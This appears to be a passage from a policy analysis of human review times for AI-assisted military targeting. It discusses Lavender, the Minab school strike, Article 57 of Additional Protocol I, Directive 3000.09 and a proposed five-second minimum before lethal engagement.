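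The pace of strikes cannot supply the missing number. A thousand targets in a day is compatible with a minute of attention for each or with months of preparation, depending on how many people reviewed them and when they started. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of US press reports, says that about 20 people can now do in hours what once took 2,000 analysts weeks. If 20 people had divided the first day's targets among themselves and worked without a break, they would have had:

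20 people × 24 hours × 60 minutes / 1,000 targets ≈ 29 minutes per target

This is only an illustration, because nobody has reported that 20 people handled all the targets or that they began that morning. It shows how wrong a guess based only on the number of strikes could be.

A strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, and writes that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Money.bg describes preliminary findings that the coordinates came from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, while public satellite images show that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017.

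If those findings are right, the data were around nine years old, compared with ten seconds in Bryant and Smith's experiment. More time studying the coordinates would not have shown a reviewer that they were out of date, but a recent image might have shown the separate building and the bright murals on its walls. It is not publicly known whether anyone looked at a recent image or had time to. It is also unclear how much the software contributed, since an old database entry can mislead people with or without AI.

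### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A driver can see most of what they need to know through the windscreen and in the mirrors, and learns more with each glance. A strike reviewer works from a file, and to find out whether a phone has changed hands, may have to request recent calls, look for a second source or ask another unit to watch the house. These steps take minutes or hours, most of which is spent waiting.

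Reviewers also have to answer different questions from Lu's participants, who had to say where the cars were and how fast they were moving. Location may be easy for a reviewer, because software supplies an address. It is harder to establish who the person is and whether the law allows an attack on them. Facial recognition can at best help identify the person. It cannot determine whether they are a civilian, or a fighter who is no longer taking part, as Andersin explains in an article for the Lieber Institute. One of +972's sources asked whether someone who helps Hamas without being paid, or someone who has left the group, counts as a member. More viewing time cannot settle that definition, which someone has to decide before any reviewer can apply it.

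An automated car can slow to a stop if the driver does not respond, and an officer reviewing a strike can similarly withhold approval. The target may then escape and later kill someone, but the officer can often approve the strike another day, whereas a strike that kills the wrong person cannot be undone.

How certain the reviewer should be depends on how much worse the second mistake is. Suppose killing a civilian by mistake is k times as bad as letting a militant go. If the chance that the identification is right is p, approving the strike does more good than harm only when:

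p > k × (1 − p)

If the list is 90% accurate, approving a strike makes sense only if a wrongful killing is less than nine times as bad as a missed militant. An officer who thinks it is ten times as bad should therefore not approve a strike based on the list alone, even before counting the harm to the man's family. This calculation is not part of the law of war, but it shows why an error rate that sounds low can still call for another check.

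Drivers also learn from their mistakes. If they pull out too soon, they hear a horn or have to brake, and over the years they learn how long to look. A reviewer may see only a destroyed building and never learn who was inside. B. said officers cut back their checks because Lavender was usually right, but the investigation's only evidence of that accuracy is internal checks such as the early sample. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer after a strike. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that no one had questioned. Without feedback after strikes, reviewers can feel that 20 seconds is enough, whatever the true error rate is.

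### What Article 57 requires

The main rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack fighters and military objects but not civilians. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

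Article 57 sets out the precautions that attackers must take to apply these principles. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) divides the article into seven components, starting with a general duty of constant care to spare civilians. Four of the others directly affect how long a review takes.

| Duty under Article 57 | What someone has to find out | What a glance at the file can show |
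|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | Who the person is, and whether they are a fighter or taking a direct part in hostilities | That the file calls the person a fighter |
| Choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians | Whether a smaller bomb, or a strike at another time or place, would do | Which weapon and time the plan proposes |
| Refrain from a disproportionate attack | Who else is likely to be there, and whether the expected harm is excessive | The estimate in the file |
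| Cancel or suspend the attack if it proves unlawful | Whether anything has changed since the last check | The date of the last update |

At a glance, a person can still notice a missing estimate or a suspicious date, but cannot confirm that the entries are correct or judge proportionality, which requires weighing unlike things against each other. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross insists that people must make these legal determinations themselves. It warns that automation bias can turn a person into a "human rubber stamp", especially under pressure.

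The Protocol does not bind every country in these wars as a treaty. According to a summary, *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. But the principle of distinction also binds states as customary law, and the IDF says it follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

Article 57 sets no minimum time. It requires what is "feasible", which lawyers generally take to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. US weapons policy calls for human judgement but also sets no minimum time. The law also does not set one level of certainty for every attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that a single fixed threshold for certainty reflects neither how armed forces select targets nor the balance the law is meant to strike.

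This flexibility helps the captain of a ship under attack, for whom another minute may not be feasible, much more than it helps an officer reviewing a strike on a man who has gone home for the night. One of +972's sources defended the quick checks by saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every target. But in Gaza the shortage of time came mainly from the number of people the army wanted to strike, and an army has some control over that number. Armed forces sometimes slow down deliberately. An article on Wavell Room, a British military website, describes "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties, because a slower decision gives people time to see and understand more.

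### How a queue uses up the time

A driver handles one takeover at a time and may have hours before the next, while people reviewing strikes may face a list that never gets shorter. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, or over 300 a day since the war began.

One reviewer can clear 180 cases an hour at 20 seconds each, or six an hour at 10 minutes each. The table applies these rates to 1,000 targets in a day, about as many as on the first day in Iran, assuming that reviewers work eight-hour shifts and do nothing else.

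| Time per case | Cases per reviewer per hour | Work for 1,000 cases | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 17 hours | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 167 hours | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 1,000 hours | 125 |

Twenty-one reviewers would add little to the number of people needed to carry out 1,000 strikes in a day. At ten minutes per name, 100 reviewers could have checked all 37,000 of Lavender's names in less than eight working days. These estimates are optimistic, because qualified analysts are scarce in wartime and each call to check a fact also takes up someone else's time. Still, they suggest that very short reviews result partly from decisions about staffing and how many targets to attack.

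B.'s account also suggests that the number of names alone did not force him to stop at 20 seconds each. If "dozens" of names a day meant 60, he spent only 20 minutes a day on them, when an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each name. Other duties may have filled the rest of his day. He said that he and his colleagues were under constant pressure to supply more targets, and that the short check saved a lot of time.

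A longer check on too few staff creates a different problem. Suppose that 60 names arrive every hour and one reviewer spends ten minutes on each. The backlog grows by 54 an hour, and after eight hours 432 names are waiting, which is 72 hours of work. By the time the reviewer reaches the last of them, that person may have moved house or given away their phone. The number of reviewers on duty therefore has to be at least:

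names per hour × minutes per name / 60

In this example that is ten, plus a few more because names do not arrive evenly.

Whether a ten-minute check is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes it finds. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, a 20-second check finds none of them and a ten-minute check finds half. The longer check takes 161 more hours and finds 50 mistakes, or about three hours for each wrongly listed person it finds. The share found is invented, and the ten-minute check would also find none if the file held nothing that could expose a mistake.

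Some goals for the speed of military decisions allow much less than ten minutes. NDTV describes a goal of "a thousand decisions", meaning that staff sort 1,000 objects into friend or foe within an hour. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each object, and 20 people sharing the work would have 72 seconds. But sorting comes well before approving a strike, and an object marked as hostile may still go through several more reviews.

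### When a short final check may be enough

Those further reviews are the main argument for accepting quick approvals. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, from the University of Southern Denmark, describes decisions on the use of force as a "complex and multi-layered process". By the time a target reaches the last officer, analysts may have spent weeks on the file, and specialists may have chosen the weapon and estimated the harm to civilians. The last officer then only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. This is compatible with Article 57, which places most of its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", not on the last person to approve it.

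According to +972's sources, before the war an Israeli officer who wanted to kill a senior commander at home had to cross-check the evidence of the commander's role and find out where he lived and when he was there. After that work, 20 seconds for a final check could be reasonable. This approach suits fixed military sites such as airfields even better, because they do not move and planners can prepare the file long before a war.

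The defence works only if the earlier review took place, and the IDF and the six officers disagree about whether it did. The IDF says that an analyst independently verifies every target. The officers said that for junior suspects this step had shrunk to the check B. described. After that check, a strike still depended on an assessment of the harm to civilians. But two of the sources said, and the IDF denies, that the army had set a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect and that nobody weighed the cases individually.

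Earlier work also has to be current. The school in Minab may have been on a target list that analysts prepared carefully when the building was still part of the base. If so, the final reviewer had to notice that the site had changed in the years since, and a new picture would have been the most useful thing to request.

Having several people review a strike protects civilians far better when the reviewers use different evidence. If three people each miss half of the mistakes independently, one mistake in eight gets past all of them (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Half get through if all three rely on the same faulty entry, because they miss the same mistakes. Three signatures on a file are weak evidence of its quality unless it is clear what each person checked.

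B. also argued for relying on the machine, saying he trusted a statistical tool more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgement, and the investigation gives no error rate for officers working without Lavender, so it cannot show that they would have made fewer mistakes. There is little evidence on outcomes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars of early US use of military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the AI reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the AI was introduced, though other things may have caused the rise.

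Software could still make a short review more thorough. The ICRC accepts that careful use of such tools may help armed forces analyse information faster and reduce the risk to civilians, for example by alerting the forces to people nearby. If a program put the latest satellite image, the recent users of a phone and the likely residents of a house into one file, the reviewer would have the evidence in view, much as a driver does. A reviewer might then do in two minutes what used to take an hour of calls, as long as commanders did not use the time saved to add more names to the list.

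## The proposal for a five-second minimum before lethal engagement

Article 57 lets the people who carry out a review decide how long it takes. Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wants Congress to set a minimum. Her 2026 proposal would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement.

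The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships, vehicles and aircraft. It would exclude systems that intercept munitions in flight, such as Trophy, which stops anti-tank rockets within milliseconds. Commanders could waive the rule for operational reasons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a longer paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation with the same proposal, adds that commanders would have to notify Congress when they waived it.

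Viteznik illustrates the problem with an intelligence officer on a destroyer. Her screen shows 94% confidence that a fast attack boat is closing on the carrier group, and a recommendation to engage it. She has time to read the score, but not to ask whether the radio signals behind it came from the boat in the satellite image, or whether the software had been trained on boats of this class seen from this angle. She approves the strike. In five seconds, she could read about 20 words at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. That might be enough time to think of both questions, but hardly enough to answer either.

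### From three, seven and ten to five

The argument for five seconds has four steps:

1. With less than about three seconds, people cannot form even minimal situation awareness.
2. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which the gains shrink.
3. Combat studies show that delays of about ten seconds do harm.
4. Five seconds is therefore a defensible minimum.

*Hands on the Trigger* cites the traffic-clip experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter and the checkpoint experiments by Bryant and Smith as the basis for the figures.

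None of these experiments timed people checking a machine's advice. The three-second figure was the quickest response in a pilot group of seven, which doesn't establish a threshold of awareness. Car counts appeared to level off at seven seconds, but judgements of speed kept improving after that. The ten-second figure was the age of the positions shown on a map, so it doesn't limit how long a person should think.

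The last step, choosing five seconds, would be a compromise even if the other three steps were sound. Five is halfway between three and seven, but if understanding improves until seven seconds, a seven-second minimum would be at least as well justified. Lu's 2017 experiment did not include a five-second clip.

Viteznik also uses the Tornado shootdown, and claims that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds, a figure that is disputed. *Hands on the Trigger* cites Hawley for this figure and argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it. If that were true, a five-second minimum would guarantee only half of a time that is already too short, although ARI's ten seconds also include the missile's flight.

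### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Viteznik objects that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, never specifies what counts as human judgement. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive divides weapons by what the operator decides. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The operator's role is roughly approval with a semi-autonomous weapon and veto with an operator-supervised one, or being "in the loop" and "on the loop", as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous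 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains.

All these weapons have to pass realistic tests. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off. The weapon also has to complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt for more input. This requirement limits how long a weapon may keep going, but does not guarantee a reviewer any time.

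The directive does not set a minimum review time in seconds. Its definition of an operator-supervised weapon comes closest, because a person can prevent unacceptable damage only if they have time to notice the mistake and act. What counts as "unacceptable" depends on the case.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised systems that defend ships, vehicles or bases by engaging objects such as missiles in sudden or massed attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

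A weapon whose operator approves each target after one second could escape senior review because it is formally semi-autonomous. It would still have to allow appropriate judgement, but the directive doesn't explain how to tell whether one second is enough for that. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes the phrase as a flexible standard that in practice requires people to be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase that year without clarifying it.

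The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and published a revision in 2023. At the time, Breaking Defense, a defence news site, quoted a description of the revision as "not a major policy change". A larger change may follow from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before.

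The deadline fell on 3 September. In early October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its policy. Ruben Gallego, a US senator, had asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations. Gallego (2026) also questioned whether the 90-day deadline allowed enough time to analyse the risks.

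Other Pentagon documents suggest that the role of human review may shrink. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that predicts a move from systems in which people initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor it. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

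### Congress and the United Nations

ARI wants Congress to write the five-second minimum into law. One route is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. In June 2026, ARI's president, Carson, and the leaders of two other AI policy groups urged the armed services committees to use next year's act to keep people in control of lethal decisions (Carson, Steinhauser and Beall, 2026). Their closing request does not mention a number of seconds.

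The vote reported in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* shows that senators are willing to legislate on autonomous weapons, but it is not evidence that they have adopted a minimum review time.

Governments are also discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. A group of government experts there keeps revising a draft known as the "rolling text". Human Rights Watch (2025) criticised the draft for not prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, and objected that a background paper by the group's chair considered human control only as a way of complying with the law of war.

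A rule requiring human control would imply some review time, because people cannot control an attack they have had no chance to examine. But an inspector could not derive a specific minimum time from the rule, and Human Rights Watch's criticisms do not show whether the draft sets one. The United States would have to give up some flexibility to accept a minimum, because its position in the talks relies on the same "appropriate levels" of judgement as the directive.

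### The case for a minimum that may be too short

Viteznik proposes a presumption that, in many situations, judgement is unreliable when operators have less than five seconds. She doesn't claim that five seconds is enough for a good decision, and *Hands on the Trigger* calls time "necessary but insufficient". Operators also need training, a display that shows the reasons for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question recommendations. The armed services could require longer reviews where mistakes are hard to reverse, many civilians are nearby or the type of target is ambiguous.

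The weak evidence for exactly five seconds matters less if the rule is only a presumption. A legal minimum can be useful if it excludes review times that are plainly too short, even if it doesn't identify when a review becomes reliable. In the driving research, drivers with a visual task took more than two seconds on average just to begin steering or braking, so an officer who approves a strike after one second has almost certainly not checked it.

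A minimum time is also easier to audit than a requirement for appropriate judgement. Suppose an operator approved 400 strikes after an average of 1.3 seconds each. An inspector could tell from the log alone that the operator had broken a five-second rule, but would have to argue about whether the operator had used appropriate judgement. Outsiders currently have little information to audit. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

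The log would prove only that five seconds had passed, not that the operator had used them to check. Recording which images and reports the operator opened would give stronger evidence, but it still wouldn't prove that the operator had thought about them.

The proposal would also make commanders justify removing a person from the decision. ARI wants a person to approve attacks by default, and fully autonomous attacks to need a waiver or an exclusion. This may be more valuable than the five seconds, but Congress could achieve it without setting a minimum time by requiring a person to approve each target.

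### When the five seconds start and stop

The five-second clock could start when the software produces a recommendation, when the recommendation reaches the operator's screen, or when the operator opens it. If it starts when the software produces the recommendation and the network takes three seconds to deliver it, the operator has only two seconds left. To protect thinking time, the rule would have to start the clock when the operator can see both the recommendation and its supporting evidence. It should also restart the clock if the target or the evidence changes.

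The end of the five-second period matters just as much. A glide bomb may fly for a minute before it hits, so if the rule counted time until impact, an operator could approve a strike in a fraction of a second and still comply. The five seconds would have to end before launch, or before the last moment when someone could still call off the weapon.

Several recommendations can also arrive together. If 20 appear at once and each has its own five-second clock, all 20 clocks run out at the same time. A single operator would then have:

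5 seconds × 1 operator / 20 recommendations = 0.25 seconds per recommendation

A system could comply with the five-second minimum by presenting 20 targets at once, which would leave a person a quarter of a second to review each one. To prevent this, the rule would have to require a person to review each target separately for at least five seconds. Twenty targets would then take at least 100 seconds.

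### What the operator sees

Viteznik's officer would gain little from looking at a score of 94% for another five seconds. If the score is accurate, six in every 100 such recommendations are wrong, but she can't tell from the score which six. She would need to see what the software had matched, how old each piece of evidence was and where the sources disagreed.

Directive 3000.09 covers part of this. Its display rules address how the system is working and which actions it will take, and it also calls for technologies and data sources to be transparent and explainable to the relevant personnel. However, it does not require the operator's screen to show evidence from outside the recommendation.

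Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help, for example by comparing a proposed target with a public map and flagging discrepancies for a person to review. In Minab, such a check might have flagged the school building, which had been separated from the military site. A person could notice the warning in less than five seconds but would need much longer to resolve it, and the approve button would have to stay locked until they did.

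### Whether silence means yes

Viteznik's wording requires five seconds to pass before an engagement. This could mean a wait before the operator can approve a strike, or a countdown in which the operator can only veto it.

*Hands on the Trigger* appears to intend the five seconds as time for a person to decide whether to approve an attack, since it proposes that the weapon wait for approval by default. But it also calls them a decision window before "autonomous lethal engagement", which could describe a countdown after which the weapon fires unless someone stops it. A law would have to specify which rule applies.

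Viteznik says that five seconds is a minimum, not a maximum. This is true if the weapon waits for approval, because an operator who needs another minute can take it. But if the weapon fires at the end of a countdown unless the operator stops it, and the countdown is set to the legal minimum, five seconds is also the most the operator gets. Some operators would not react in that time. Among drivers having a phone conversation, an estimated 13% or so would not have started to steer or brake within five seconds. Weapon operators would be trained and probably more alert, but any who reacted too late would let the strike go ahead.

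### Waivers and exclusions

Under ARI's proposal, operational commanders could waive the minimum. They know the situation best, but they also have the most to gain from a faster attack. The directive gives the power to waive its senior review to a much higher official, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but there would be no time to consult the Deputy Secretary about a boat that is already approaching.

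Notifying Congress would discourage careless waivers, but the effect depends on how much each waiver covers. A waiver for a whole campaign would suspend the rule for thousands of strikes with a single notice. The June memorandum sets stricter limits on another kind of exception. Agencies may keep an AI supplier that has repeatedly violated the memorandum's policy, but only for up to a year at a time, and they must report the exception to the White House within 30 days. A waiver of the five-second minimum could similarly name the weapon and the mission, expire after a set period and require a count of the strikes made under it.

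The exclusion for incoming munitions is harder to control because it depends on identifying the munition correctly. The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so under ARI's exclusion the five-second minimum would probably not have applied to the engagement that Viteznik uses to argue for it. The minimum also would not have applied to the false ballistic missile that led to the loss of the US Navy F-18. A narrower exclusion could cover only short-range systems such as Trophy and require Patriot crews to take the five seconds whenever the time to impact allowed it.

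One-way attack drones raise a similar difficulty. They fly like small aircraft and explode like missiles, so the law would have to classify them as either platforms or munitions.

### What five seconds would cost

Critics could object that an enemy without such a rule would shoot first. According to the revised US targeting doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". Institutional pressure to adopt such systems is also growing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

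A five-second minimum would add very little time to strikes that people plan in advance. Five seconds for each of 1,000 targets would take one person 83 minutes. A boat approaching at 40 knots would come about 100 metres closer in five seconds, which would seldom matter to a ship that detected it kilometres away, but could matter a great deal at close range.

The total delay grows with the number of targets, so an operator facing 50 hostile drones would need more than four minutes to give each one five seconds. More operators could share the work, or one approval could cover a clearly defined group. The directive already allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. But approving a group after five seconds brings back the problem of an operator judging 20 targets at a glance.

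Viteznik replies that US forces already cope with delays, such as data arriving late over a slow network. This is a poor comparison, because a network delay makes the information older without giving anyone more time to think. She also says Aegis and Patriot leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. The rule would lengthen those windows only if they are shorter than five seconds.

The objection is strongest when the enemy has jammed the link between a weapon and its operator. Nobody can approve a target the weapon finds, however long the law makes it wait. *Hands on the Trigger* considers this the best military argument for autonomy, but also says mistakes are especially dangerous here because nobody can recall the weapon. The rule would prevent the attack entirely unless the operator had selected the target before losing contact or a commander had issued a waiver. The underlying disagreement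 is over whether a weapon should ever attack without a person's approval, and the choice between five seconds and ten does not affect it.

### Five seconds as a legal excuse

A minimum could also make very short reviews look adequate. The Israeli officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each name would have complied with four times the required time, and Captain Rogers, who had more than three and a half minutes, with about 44 times. An officer accused of approving an unlawful strike could cite the log as evidence that they had taken longer than Congress required.

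Congress could state that compliance with the minimum doesn't make an attack lawful and that every duty under the law of war still applies. This would prevent compliance from being used as a defence in court, but it might not change habits. The officers in +972's investigation said the army required little checking and that little was done. A published minimum could also lead to little checking if commanders under pressure to find targets treated it as the expected time.

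Nobody has tested whether a minimum review time for weapons would shorten the usual review, so the size of this risk is unknown. It depends partly on how long operators take now. If most approvals take one second, a five-second minimum would be an improvement. If most take several minutes, the rule would add almost no protection and might encourage commanders to cut the reviews. The proposal would be easier to judge if the Pentagon published how long its reviews take.

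### A fixed floor or a time set by the case

Some researchers want automated cars to give each driver a time budget based on the driver's attention and the traffic. A weapon could similarly give its operator more time when the evidence conflicts or civilians are nearby. This fits the problem better than one minimum for every target, but it requires deciding how much time each case needs. If the software sets the time based on its own confidence, operators will have the least time to review its most confident mistakes. If a commander sets it, pressure for more strikes may shorten every review. A fixed minimum is harder to shorten in this way, as long as waivers remain rare.

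Testing could set a minimum time for each weapon, so that no one would have to choose it in battle. Before a weapon entered service, trained operators would review realistic recommendations, some containing planted mistakes, under different time limits. The Pentagon would decide beforehand what share of the mistakes they had to catch and how many correct recommendations they could reject. The shortest time that met both standards would become the minimum for that weapon. For systems that need senior review, the directive already requires a demonstration that displays and training allow appropriate judgement, and the test would provide a way to measure this.

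Such a test has to be large enough. If operators catch only 95% of mistakes, the chance that they catch 59 planted ones in a row is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If operators caught all 59 of 59 independent mistakes, that would be fairly good evidence that they catch more than 95% of mistakes like those in the test. It would not show how well they would do against an enemy's new deception or after eight hours on duty. Operators who expect planted mistakes will also check more carefully than those who have seen none for months.

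A planned strike on a person may not need a minimum review time. The software could instead keep the approve button locked until the reviewer had opened a recent image of the building and confirmed the target's identity from a second source, so the review would last as long as those checks took.
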